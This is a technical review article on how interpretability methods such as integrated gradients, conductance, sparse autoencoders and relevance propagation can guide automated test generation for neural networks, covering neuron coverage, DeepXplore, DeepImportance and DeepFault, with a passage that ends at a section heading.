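# Using interpretability to generate test cases for neural networks

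## Test cases for neural networks and what an explanation could add

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts to fit example data. To test one, engineers run it on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Labelled examples are scarce and expensive, so researchers have built test generators, which automatically produce new inputs to try to expose wrong outputs. The separate field of interpretability tries to explain what in a network or its input causes a particular output. If an explanation shows which part of an image or which neurons determined an output, a test generator can focus on them.

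### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A programmer who writes a square-root function knows what it should return, and can make it raise an error on a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a neural network, which accepts any array of numbers of the right shape. A classifier of animal pictures, given a photograph of a car, returns the name of an animal without raising an error.

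No document lists the correct outputs either. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that people train networks because nobody can write down the right answer for every input, which also leaves testers with no standard to check outputs against.

Testers of ordinary software usually measure thoroughness by counting the statements or branches their tests execute. This measure also fails for neural networks, because a network runs much the same arithmetic on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly picked image can execute all of a network's code while activating under 10% of its neurons. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the difference to the number of paths an input takes. An input to a sequential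 program follows a single path to its output, whereas an input to a network activates a large set of paths at once, which together determine the output.

### The parts of a test generator

A small network might, for example, read a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, white on black, and return ten confidences, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest confidence. A test generator for this network starts from a seed, an existing image such as a 4 that the network classifies correctly. It then applies a mutation, a change that turns the seed into a new test input. Riccio and Tonella sort mutations by whether they alter the pixels directly, the compressed code from which a generative network produces an image, or a hand-built model of the domain, which for digits can be a set of curves with movable control points.

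Most mutations achieve nothing, so the generator also needs a search objective, which is a measure of its progress. The objective might be the network's confidence in "4", which the search tries to lower, or a coverage criterion, which measures how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search works with coverage. After each round, the generator uses the coverage measurement to choose seeds and direct the next mutations, until coverage reaches a target or the budget runs out.

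Testers call whatever decides if the network's answer is right the oracle. Dunn and colleagues write $O(x)$ for the correct label of an input $x$, and count a test as failing when the network's prediction differs from $O(x)$. Nobody has $O(x)$ for a newly generated image, so the generator reuses the seed's label and keeps the mutation small enough that the label plausibly still applies. This relies on label preservation, the assumption that the mutation doesn't change the correct label, which can fail. If the mutation closes the open top of the 4, for example, a person would read a 9, and a network that answers "9" would be correct.

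A validity check instead tests whether the image belongs to the domain. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from that domain, so a cloud of grey specks is invalid. The closed-up 4 is valid but has the wrong expected label, so a generator that checks only validity would accept it.

### Failures, faults and the size of the change

A failure is one wrong output on one input. A fault is the underlying defect, and one fault can cause many failures. If a network reads every 4 with a short stem as a 9, a generator could find five hundred failing images that all come from that single fault. In *CAFD*, a paper on selecting fault-revealing inputs, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) therefore call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by failure rates.

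Counting faults is harder because a network has no faulty line of code to identify. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) group misclassified inputs by similarity and treat each cluster as one fault. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use a version in which an existing image network produces a description of each failing image and an algorithm groups the descriptions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the count an approximation, and it is a loose one. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a different definition, from a taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues, that ties a fault to a human mistake in development or training. By that definition, one batch of mislabelled training images is one fault, but the failures it causes might fall into several clusters.

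The kind of fault that a test can reach also depends on how far the mutation may go. A robustness test makes a tiny change and requires the answer to stay the same. Formally, the new image $\hat{x}$ must lie within a distance $d$ of the seed $x$:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_p \le d$$

With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $d$. If $d$ is small enough, a person sees the same 4 as before and the borrowed label is still correct. All the testing approaches that Huang and colleagues surveyed were of this type.

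Tests that make small pixel changes can expose only those faults in which such a change flips the output. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. An imperceptible change cannot make a clear sky overcast, so a robustness test is unsuited to revealing that the classifier relies on the sky. A functional test uses a new, realistic input, such as a 4 in an unfamiliar handwriting or the same castle in different weather. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) links functional tests to the question of whether a network copes with situations missing from its training data. The oracle is weaker for functional tests, because a larger change can alter the correct label. Dunn and colleagues had earlier asked people to judge images made by their own method, which changes shapes, textures and colours, and about 80% of the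 tests had kept the seed's label.

### Kinds of explanation

An input attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly, is a natural choice of score but fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it is the only input.

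Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, for images usually an all-black one, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's confidence in the chosen answer, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 passes through the network.

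In the digit classifier, a background pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and the formula gives the pixel a score of zero, however strongly the output depends on it. But the background gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. A generator that mutates only high-scoring pixels would change the strokes and never the gap. With a different baseline, it would mutate different pixels.

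Scores of the same kind can go to neurons. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a neuron $y$ as the share of the integrated gradients that flows through it, which they obtain by splitting the gradient with the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

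The derivatives are again those at the points along the line, and the conductance of a set of neurons is the sum of its members' conductances. Dhamdhere and colleagues tried this on an image network with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For 100 images, switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's answer, and only three images needed more than ten. When they ranked filters by an older influence score, switching off the top ten changed the answer for only five images. In a network that classified the sentiment of reviews, by contrast, a relatively large number of filters influenced every decision.

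A third approach looks for features, properties of inputs that the network represents internally, either in one neuron or in a direction across many. The main tool for finding them in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits the activations of a layer into many features, few of them active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, a decoder rebuilds the activations as $b + Dz$, and training minimises the average of

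$$\|h - b - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, $\Omega$ penalises having many active features, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. An SAE on the digit classifier might yield a feature that responds to closed loops, but "closed loop" would be a researcher's label. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every such label as a hypothesis to test on inputs that were not used to choose it. They also warn that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent, since a more specialised feature may represent it instead.

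These explanations are useful at different points in a generator. Attribution fits the mutation step best, because it identifies where to change the input. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, for example, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) draw boxes around the highest-scoring pixels of an image and mutate only the pixels inside them. Neuron importance suits the search objective, because it can identify which neurons a new input should switch on or off. A learned feature can also serve as an objective (for example, generating a digit that activates "closed loop" but is not a 9), or help to choose seeds that already contain the property. All of these explanations help the oracle little, because they describe what the network's answer depends on, and somebody still has to specify what the answer should have been.

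### What Huang and colleagues expected

In their survey of 202 papers, revised in 2020, Huang and colleagues were early in hoping that interpretability would help generate test cases. In section 8.6, on validating testing approaches, they object to coverage criteria that treat a neuron like a variable in ordinary software. A variable usually helps decide which path a program takes, but in most cases a single neuron cannot determine or change the activation pattern by itself. They therefore argue that covering single neurons does not examine what the network actually does. They propose sets of neurons as the basic unit, which would require changes to test generators, and they expected interpretability techniques to serve as "building blocks for test case generation algorithms".

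The broader reason, given in Section 8.10, is that networks are hard to test because they are black boxes, so interpretability should help refine coverage criteria and make test generation more efficient. The precedent was adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a network. Some attacks already ranked input dimensions by importance to decide what to alter. This is encouraging but limited, since a tester wants many different wrong answers and an attacker can stop at one.

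Huang and colleagues based their remark about single neurons on an argument about how networks compute and gave no measurements to support it. Later and related work is mostly consistent with it. The 3.7 filters of Dhamdhere and colleagues are few, but still more than one, and each contains many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

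Deciding which sets of neurons to cover is harder. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) had already defined coverage criteria over sets of neurons, where each set stands for a feature. The criteria require pairs of tests in which a change in one set alone changes a set in the next layer. The definitions allow any choice of sets, but a layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets, which is too many to cover. An explanation of the network would be useful for choosing among them.

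### The argument in four premises

The case for explanation-guided generation rests on four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. *The explanation identifies what drives the decision.* An explanation that does so is faithful. Looking sensible is not enough, and neither is a successful intervention: Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing a network's activations changed its answer through a route that the unedited network did not use. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when an attribution looks odd, experiments struggle to separate a misbehaving method from a misbehaving network. For testers this is a particular nuisance, because misbehaving networks are what they are looking for.

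2. *Acting on the explanation exposes failures more often than unguided search.* The comparison has to include the cost of explaining. The 20 to 300 passes that integrated gradients need for one image could have paid for trying out many random mutations. This premise can hold even where the explanation is unfaithful, since a wrong account of the mechanism may still point to a sensitive spot.

3. *The resulting inputs are valid tests.* They must belong to the domain and keep the label that the oracle assumes. Guidance may make this harder. If the network is any good, the strokes that drive its answer "4" are largely the strokes that make the digit a 4 to a person, and changing them is a quick way to change the true label.

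4. *The failures reveal faults that cheaper methods miss.* A generator that keeps pressing on one strong driver of the decision may return the same fault hundreds of times, and random mutation might have found that fault anyway. Failure counts cannot settle this. One way round the problem is to plant the faults, as Dunn and colleagues did with defects of the cloudy-sky kind, so that the tester knows in advance what there is to find.

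## Neuron coverage as a guide to test generation

Neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion designed for neural networks, simply counts active neurons. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and built it into a test generator, DeepXplore, which favors inputs that activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron is covered once at least one test input has pushed its output above a threshold $t$. For a test set $T$ and a network with the set of neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

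$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" instead of "for at least one", but the paper's text uses the definition given here.

In a made-up example, a network reads images of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network has four neurons, and the test set contains two images.

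| Neuron | Output | Image A: $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | Image B: $a=0.2$, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $n_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | 0 | 0.7 |
| $n_3$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $n_4$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A covers $n_1$ and image B covers $n_2$, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0, $n_3$ is also covered and coverage is 75%. At the higher threshold, a tester could reach 100% by adding an all-white image, which activates $n_3$, and an all-black one, which activates $n_4$, but neither would be a sensible test. An image with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ would add nothing to coverage even if the network misclassified it, because it activates only $n_1$, which image A already covers.

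Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a test set that activates more neurons exercises more of the rules the network has learned. To support this, they compared pairs of digit images in a network of 268 neurons, where each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. Activation patterns therefore reflect the class of the input, but this does not show that activating new neurons helps tests find new faults.

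### How DeepXplore generates a test

DeepXplore avoids the need for labels by running several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong. However, the tester needs a second network, and the method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

The generator starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network at random, $F_j$, and tries to change the image so that $F_j$ abandons class $c$ while the others keep it. At the same time it picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far and tries to activate it. Both aims go into one objective:

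$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $k$ in class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the search lowers $F_j$'s confidence in class $c$, and $\lambda_2$ sets how strongly it favors coverage.

DeepXplore maximises this objective by gradient ascent. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, moves the pixels a step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Training a network uses much the same computation, but adjusts the weights and holds the input fixed. Before each step, DeepXplore modifies the gradient so that the image stays realistic. One constraint allows only changes of lighting, adding the same amount to every pixel. Others confine the change to a single rectangle, as if something blocked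 the lens, or to small dark patches that imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the app's manifest file but not delete any, so that the app keeps working. Once the networks disagree, it saves the input, updates the list of covered neurons and moves on to the next seed.

Pei and colleagues tried this on fifteen networks, for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection. They obtained between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 seeds. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

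These totals don't show how much the coverage term contributed, since rewarding disagreement alone would also have produced failures. In a smaller experiment on digits, Pei and colleagues ran the generator three times with $\lambda_2 = 0$, which removes the coverage term, and three times with $\lambda_2 = 1$. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%, from 871 to 776 in the first run.

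They considered the tradeoff worthwhile because the failures became more diverse. They measured diversity as the total pixel difference between a generated image and its own seed, which rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run. The generator could change only the lighting in these runs, so a larger difference means only that the lighting changed more, which is weak evidence that the failures had different causes.

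### Finer ways of counting

Neuron coverage is also easy to exhaust. Leaving aside the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate, DeepXplore covered every neuron of the digit networks in about seven seconds, from nine seeds. A generator that has reached 100% gets no further guidance from the criterion, so researchers have looked for finer ones. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, review the main proposals:

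- *k-multisection coverage* divides the range of outputs that a neuron produced on the training data into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If $n_1$ ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 10, images A and B cover two of its ten sections.
- *Boundary coverage* counts neurons whose output falls outside the training range. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, considers only outputs above the maximum.
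- *Top-k coverage* counts neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer for some input.
- *Surprise coverage* compares the activations for a test input with those for the training data, and counts how many different levels of dissimilarity the tests reach.

The layer-wise criterion NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), does without thresholds and sections. For a layer of $m$ neurons it averages the absolute covariances, which measure how far the outputs of two neurons vary together across the test set:

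$$\mathrm{NLC}_{l} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the variances of single neurons, and the value for the network is the sum over its layers. Kim and colleagues object that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the original inputs are still in the test set. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any input that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, NLC differed by up to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the criterion hardly reflects the other layers. They accept that NLC could still guide a generator, because any quantity that can be maximised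 is enough for that purpose.

### Whether more coverage makes better tests

These criteria are useful to a generator only if inputs that raise coverage are better tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by deliberately raising coverage. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for six classifiers and two steering networks. They then measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite, counting a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

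| Quality of the test suite | Measured by | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Success rate of the attack | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for the realism of generated images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality | Evenness of the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with defect detection came from a ten-layer digit classifier under one of the attacks. The correlations were weakly negative for a five-layer network of the same type, with the same attack and thresholds. A tester could hardly know in advance which kind of correlation a network would show.

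The attacks succeeded on average 65% of the time without the extra term, and 35% with the term at its highest weight. Some of this drop is to be expected, because a search with two aims usually does worse at each. The success rate also counts failures rather than faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a generator, which is how DeepXplore uses it, though they don't call it useless.

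Other studies of image networks had similar results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that inputs that raised coverage improved a network no more than inputs that left coverage unchanged. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, used only natural images, which avoids the complication of adversarial attacks, and found no strong correlation between the coverage criteria it examined and the number of faults.

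Nearly all of this work concerned images until October 2026, when Ren, Song and colleagues published *Antidote or Placebo?*, which tested seven criteria on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA-2. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either noisy or erroneous copies. Both kinds contained small changes such as misspellings, but only the changes in the erroneous copies flipped the model's answer. In one example, a model that judged whether two questions were equivalent kept its answer when "How" became "Htow" but changed it when "medicine" became "medicwne".

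Almost all of the increase in coverage came from the inputs being new. The erroneous copies raised coverage only 0.32% more than the noisy ones (0.28% in one passage of the results), when they should have raised it far more if coverage detected errors. In the decoder-only models, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the noisy copies and by 22.1 with the erroneous ones.

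Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a generator. It made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 seeds by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Whenever a text raised coverage, the generator queued it for further mutation.

| Guidance | Adversarial inputs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
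| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from guidance is 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The results support the first figure, which is the difference in percentage points between all three criteria together and random mutation. Together, the criteria produced 29% more adversarial inputs than random mutation. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more inputs than random mutation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

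Ren and colleagues think that coverage gives a weak signal that accumulates over many rounds of mutation, but their set-up allows another explanation. The guided generator mutates some texts repeatedly, while the baseline, as they describe it, applies random mutations to the original texts. Several accumulated changes are more likely than a single change to flip the answer, regardless of coverage, and also more likely to alter the text's meaning. To isolate the effect of coverage, the baseline would need to return randomly chosen texts to the queue just as often.

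If the coverage signal matters, the choice of criterion should matter too. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria, each with three ways of choosing seeds, on four image datasets. For each of the 84 configurations, the generator spent 15,000 rounds applying changes such as fog, blur and brightness shifts to correctly classified images, and collected the altered images that the network misclassified.

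Retraining on these images raised average accuracy on unseen generated images from 2.8% to 80.4%. The criteria produced similar improvements but had very different running times. The fastest was latent space class dispersion, which measures how far inputs lie from the centre of their class in the network's final layer. It took 126 minutes on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with about 40 hours for neuron coverage and six and a half days for k-multisection coverage. On the same dataset, the generator reached higher k-multisection coverage when it aimed for class dispersion (79.8%) than when it aimed for k-multisection coverage itself (75.8%).

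The choice of seeds made a larger difference. On CIFAR-100, a strategy that limited how often the generator could mutate any one original image improved accuracy by 84 points, while one that favoured recently mutated images improved it by only 24. The second strategy used about 7% of the available seeds on average across the datasets. Vekariya and colleagues ran no configuration without coverage guidance, so their results cannot show that coverage helped. Varied seeds and strong mutations may have caused most of the improvement.

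### The reply that coverage tracks diversity

Defenders of coverage can answer that it was never meant to detect errors directly. A varied test set is more likely to reach several different faults, and coverage might be a convenient measure of variety. Ren and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their original texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a small sample. A criterion that tracks diversity should rank the original set highest, then a large set of copies, then a smaller one. On classification tasks, this ranking held in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model. In a similar test of whether sets with two classes have higher coverage than sets with one, the expected ranking held in 30 of 33.

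Yuan and colleagues had got a different result on images, where only NLC ranked the sets by diversity. The older criteria mostly gave the highest value to the largest set, even though it consisted of noisy copies of 100 pictures. In the language models, boundary coverage ranked the sets correctly every time, but NLC did so for only one of the three models tested on classification. Testers therefore cannot assume that a criterion that tracks diversity in one kind of network will track it in another.

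Kim and colleagues also question the expected ranking. They made noisy copies of 100 carefully chosen images and compared the resulting neuron activity with that for a full test set of 10,000. The measured difference between the two distributions was about 0.00008, compared with 0.011 when all 100 images came from a single cluster. A set of near-duplicates can thus produce quite diverse neuron activity. Kim and colleagues also distinguish diversity from coverage, since a varied collection of rare cases may leave ordinary ones untested.

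The reply still has some merit, because varied tests are useful. But testers who want diversity can measure it directly, without recording every neuron. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also found no strong correlation between surprise coverage and diversity on natural images.

### What the count leaves out

An example that Pei and colleagues used to motivate neuron coverage also shows a weakness in it. They imagined a network that distinguishes faces from cars, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. A clown with a red nose might activate both, and the network might classify him as a car. Random tests would rarely include a clown, but neuron coverage would not require one either. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the other, so both count as covered even if no test activates them together. Huang and colleagues had this problem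 with single neurons in mind.

The count also gives every neuron the same weight, although Dhamdhere and colleagues had found that an answer can depend on just a few filters. A generator guided by neuron coverage gets as much credit for activating a neuron that affects no answer as for activating one that matters, and it may devote most of its search to neurons that have no effect. To do better, it needs a way to identify the neurons that decisions depend on, which the seven criteria in Ren and colleagues' study don't provide. The study left out importance-driven coverage, the criterion used by DeepImportance, because it has to trace each output back through the network's layers, which Ren and colleagues considered often impractical in testing.

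## Directing tests at the neurons that drive decisions

A tester who wants to concentrate on a few neurons has two main ways of choosing them. The tester can look for the neurons that contribute most to the network's outputs, or for neurons that tend to be active when the network is wrong.

### Tracing an output back to its neurons

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, take the first approach. Their method, DeepImportance, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that Bach and colleagues had introduced in 2015 to score pixels. It starts from the network's score for a class, before the last step turns scores into confidences, and distributes that amount backwards through the layers. The relevance of each neuron is split among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

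$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\;R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ for the current input, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to $k$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The inner sum runs over all neurons that feed into $k$ (the index printed in the paper is a mistake).

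Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 6, and three neurons with outputs 3, 2 and 1 feed it through weights of 0, 1 and 4. Their contributions are 0, 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so these are also their shares of the relevance. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1.5 would count the first two neurons and miss the third, even though the third receives the most relevance and the first receives none.

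DeepImportance repeats this for every training image, adds up each neuron's relevance, and keeps the $m$ neurons with the highest totals in one layer, usually the last hidden one. Gerasimou and colleagues mostly set $m$ between 6 and 12. Because the ranking uses totals, a neuron that matters only for images of the digit 4 can rank below one that contributes a little to every digit.

### Counting combinations

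DeepImportance then groups each important neuron's outputs on the training data into clusters of similar values. It sets the number of clusters for each neuron using an index that is high when values lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. A combination consists of one cluster from each important neuron. Each test input counts towards the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations, and importance-driven coverage is the share of combinations that the test set reaches.

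In a made-up example, neuron $p$ has two clusters, centred on 0.1 and 0.9. Neuron $q$ has three, centred on 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and neuron $r$ has two, centred on 0.2 and 1.0. The three neurons have $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ combinations of clusters.

| Test image | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | high, middle, low |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | high, middle, low |
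| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | low, high, high |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | high, low, high |

The four images reach three combinations, so coverage is 25%. Image 2 doesn't raise coverage because image 1 already reached the same combination. Unlike neuron coverage, this criterion would also require the clown with the red nose, as long as the nose neuron and the red neuron are both among the important ones.

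However, the number of cluster combinations grows rapidly with the number of neurons. In the experiments, six neurons with two to four clusters each gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. On one digit-recognition network, the standard test images reached 58.8% of the combinations for six neurons but only 4.5% for twelve. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of another network, with two clusters each, would give about $10^{25}$ combinations.

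### What a generator would need

Importance-driven coverage measures a test set and does not produce one. To build a generator on it, a tester could pick a combination that no test has reached, with centres $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and change the pixels of a seed to minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{m} \big(a_n(x) - c_n\big)^2$$

To find images that produce new combinations of neuron activations, the tester can use gradient descent, as in DeepXplore. A simpler method is to mutate seed images at random and keep every image that reaches a new combination. Either way, the tester must limit the changes so that the image stays valid and keeps its label. Some combinations may also be impossible for any real digit, for example if one neuron responds to a closed loop at the top and another to a gap in the same place. The search would waste time on these combinations, or reach them with an image that is no longer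 a digit.

Gerasimou and colleagues did not build such a generator. They added noisy images and the output of four existing adversarial attacks to the standard test sets, and measured how coverage changed. In one experiment they added noise either to the most relevant pixels of each image or to the same number of random pixels (15 for digits). Coverage was slightly higher with noise in the relevant pixels for every network and every value of $m$. With six neurons, it was 65.8% compared with 64.2% on one digit network, and 28.5% compared with 26.0% on a steering network. Coverage under most of the older criteria rose more with noise in random pixels.

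The attacks gave a somewhat clearer signal. On a third digit network, adding noisy images raised importance-driven coverage from 47.0% to 48.1%, while adding adversarial images raised it to between 49.8% and 51.6%. The noisy images are a useful control because they are new, but the networks still classified 97.4% of them correctly on average. But strong neuron activation coverage, an older criterion that doesn't use importance, stayed at 13.8% with the noisy images and rose to 71.3% and 83.2% with two of the attacks. Importance-driven coverage did better on the fourth attack, which did not raise the older measure.

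### Whether relevant neurons cause the answer

To show that their ranking finds important neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues compared the top six or eight with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They altered the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how far each group's activations moved. In one digit network, the top neurons' activations moved 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for the random neurons. In the steering network, the distances were 2.83 and 1.16.

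This comparison is weaker than it looks because the same relevance method selected both the pixels and the neurons. The result mainly shows that the method's pixel scores and neuron scores are consistent with each other. The experiment also did not record whether the network's answer changed. A more direct test would switch off the important neurons and measure how the output changes, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did with high-conductance filters.

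In the last hidden layer, a neuron with high relevance to a class causes a large part of that class's score. The score for class $c$ is the sum of $a_j w_{jc}$ over the neurons in that layer, plus a constant, so switching off neuron $j$ lowers the score by exactly $a_j w_{jc}$. This amount is also the neuron's relevance if we ignore the constant.

A neuron with high relevance for a class may still have no effect on the network's answer. Suppose a neuron that responds to a vertical stroke adds 3 to the scores for both "4" and "9". It has high relevance for "4", but switching it off lowers both scores equally, so the network still answers "4". A tester looking for confusions between the two digits would do better to rank neurons by how much they change the gap between the scores. For neurons in earlier layers, even the effect on a single score is uncertain, because switching one off may cause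 later neurons to switch on or off.

### Neurons that are active during failures

The second approach comes from debugging ordinary software. If failing tests execute a line of code often and passing tests rarely do, a programmer looks for the bug there first. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, treat neurons in the same way. For each neuron they count how often it is active and inactive when the network is right, and how often when it is wrong. A suspiciousness formula turns these four counts into a score. One of the three they tried is Ochiai, which in its usual form is

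$$S = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f + i_f)(a_f + a_s)}}$$

where $a_f$ and $i_f$ are the numbers of failures during which the neuron was active and inactive, and $a_s$ is the number of correct answers during which it was active.

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images. A neuron active during 80 of the failures and 100 of the correct answers scores $80/\sqrt{100 \times 180} \approx 0.60$. A neuron active during 90% of the failures and 90% of the correct answers scores $90/\sqrt{100 \times 900} = 0.30$, although it was active during more failures.

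DeepFault then generates tests by altering correctly classified images to make the suspicious neurons more active. *DeepFault* reports that the new images, made from digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, closely resembled the originals and often fooled the network.

DeepFault attributes the failures to suspicious neurons with badly calibrated weights, but the score measures only association and cannot establish the cause. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images are 9s and the network gets half of them wrong. A neuron that detects the stem of a 9, and is active on every 9 and no other image, scores $50/\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 0.50$. It ranks well above the neuron that is active on nearly everything, yet it may be what allows the network to recognise the other fifty 9s. The defect could be in a different neuron that supports the stem detector too weakly.

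This matters less to a generator, which only needs the network to fail, than to someone who wants to repair the network.

### SUNTest and its controls

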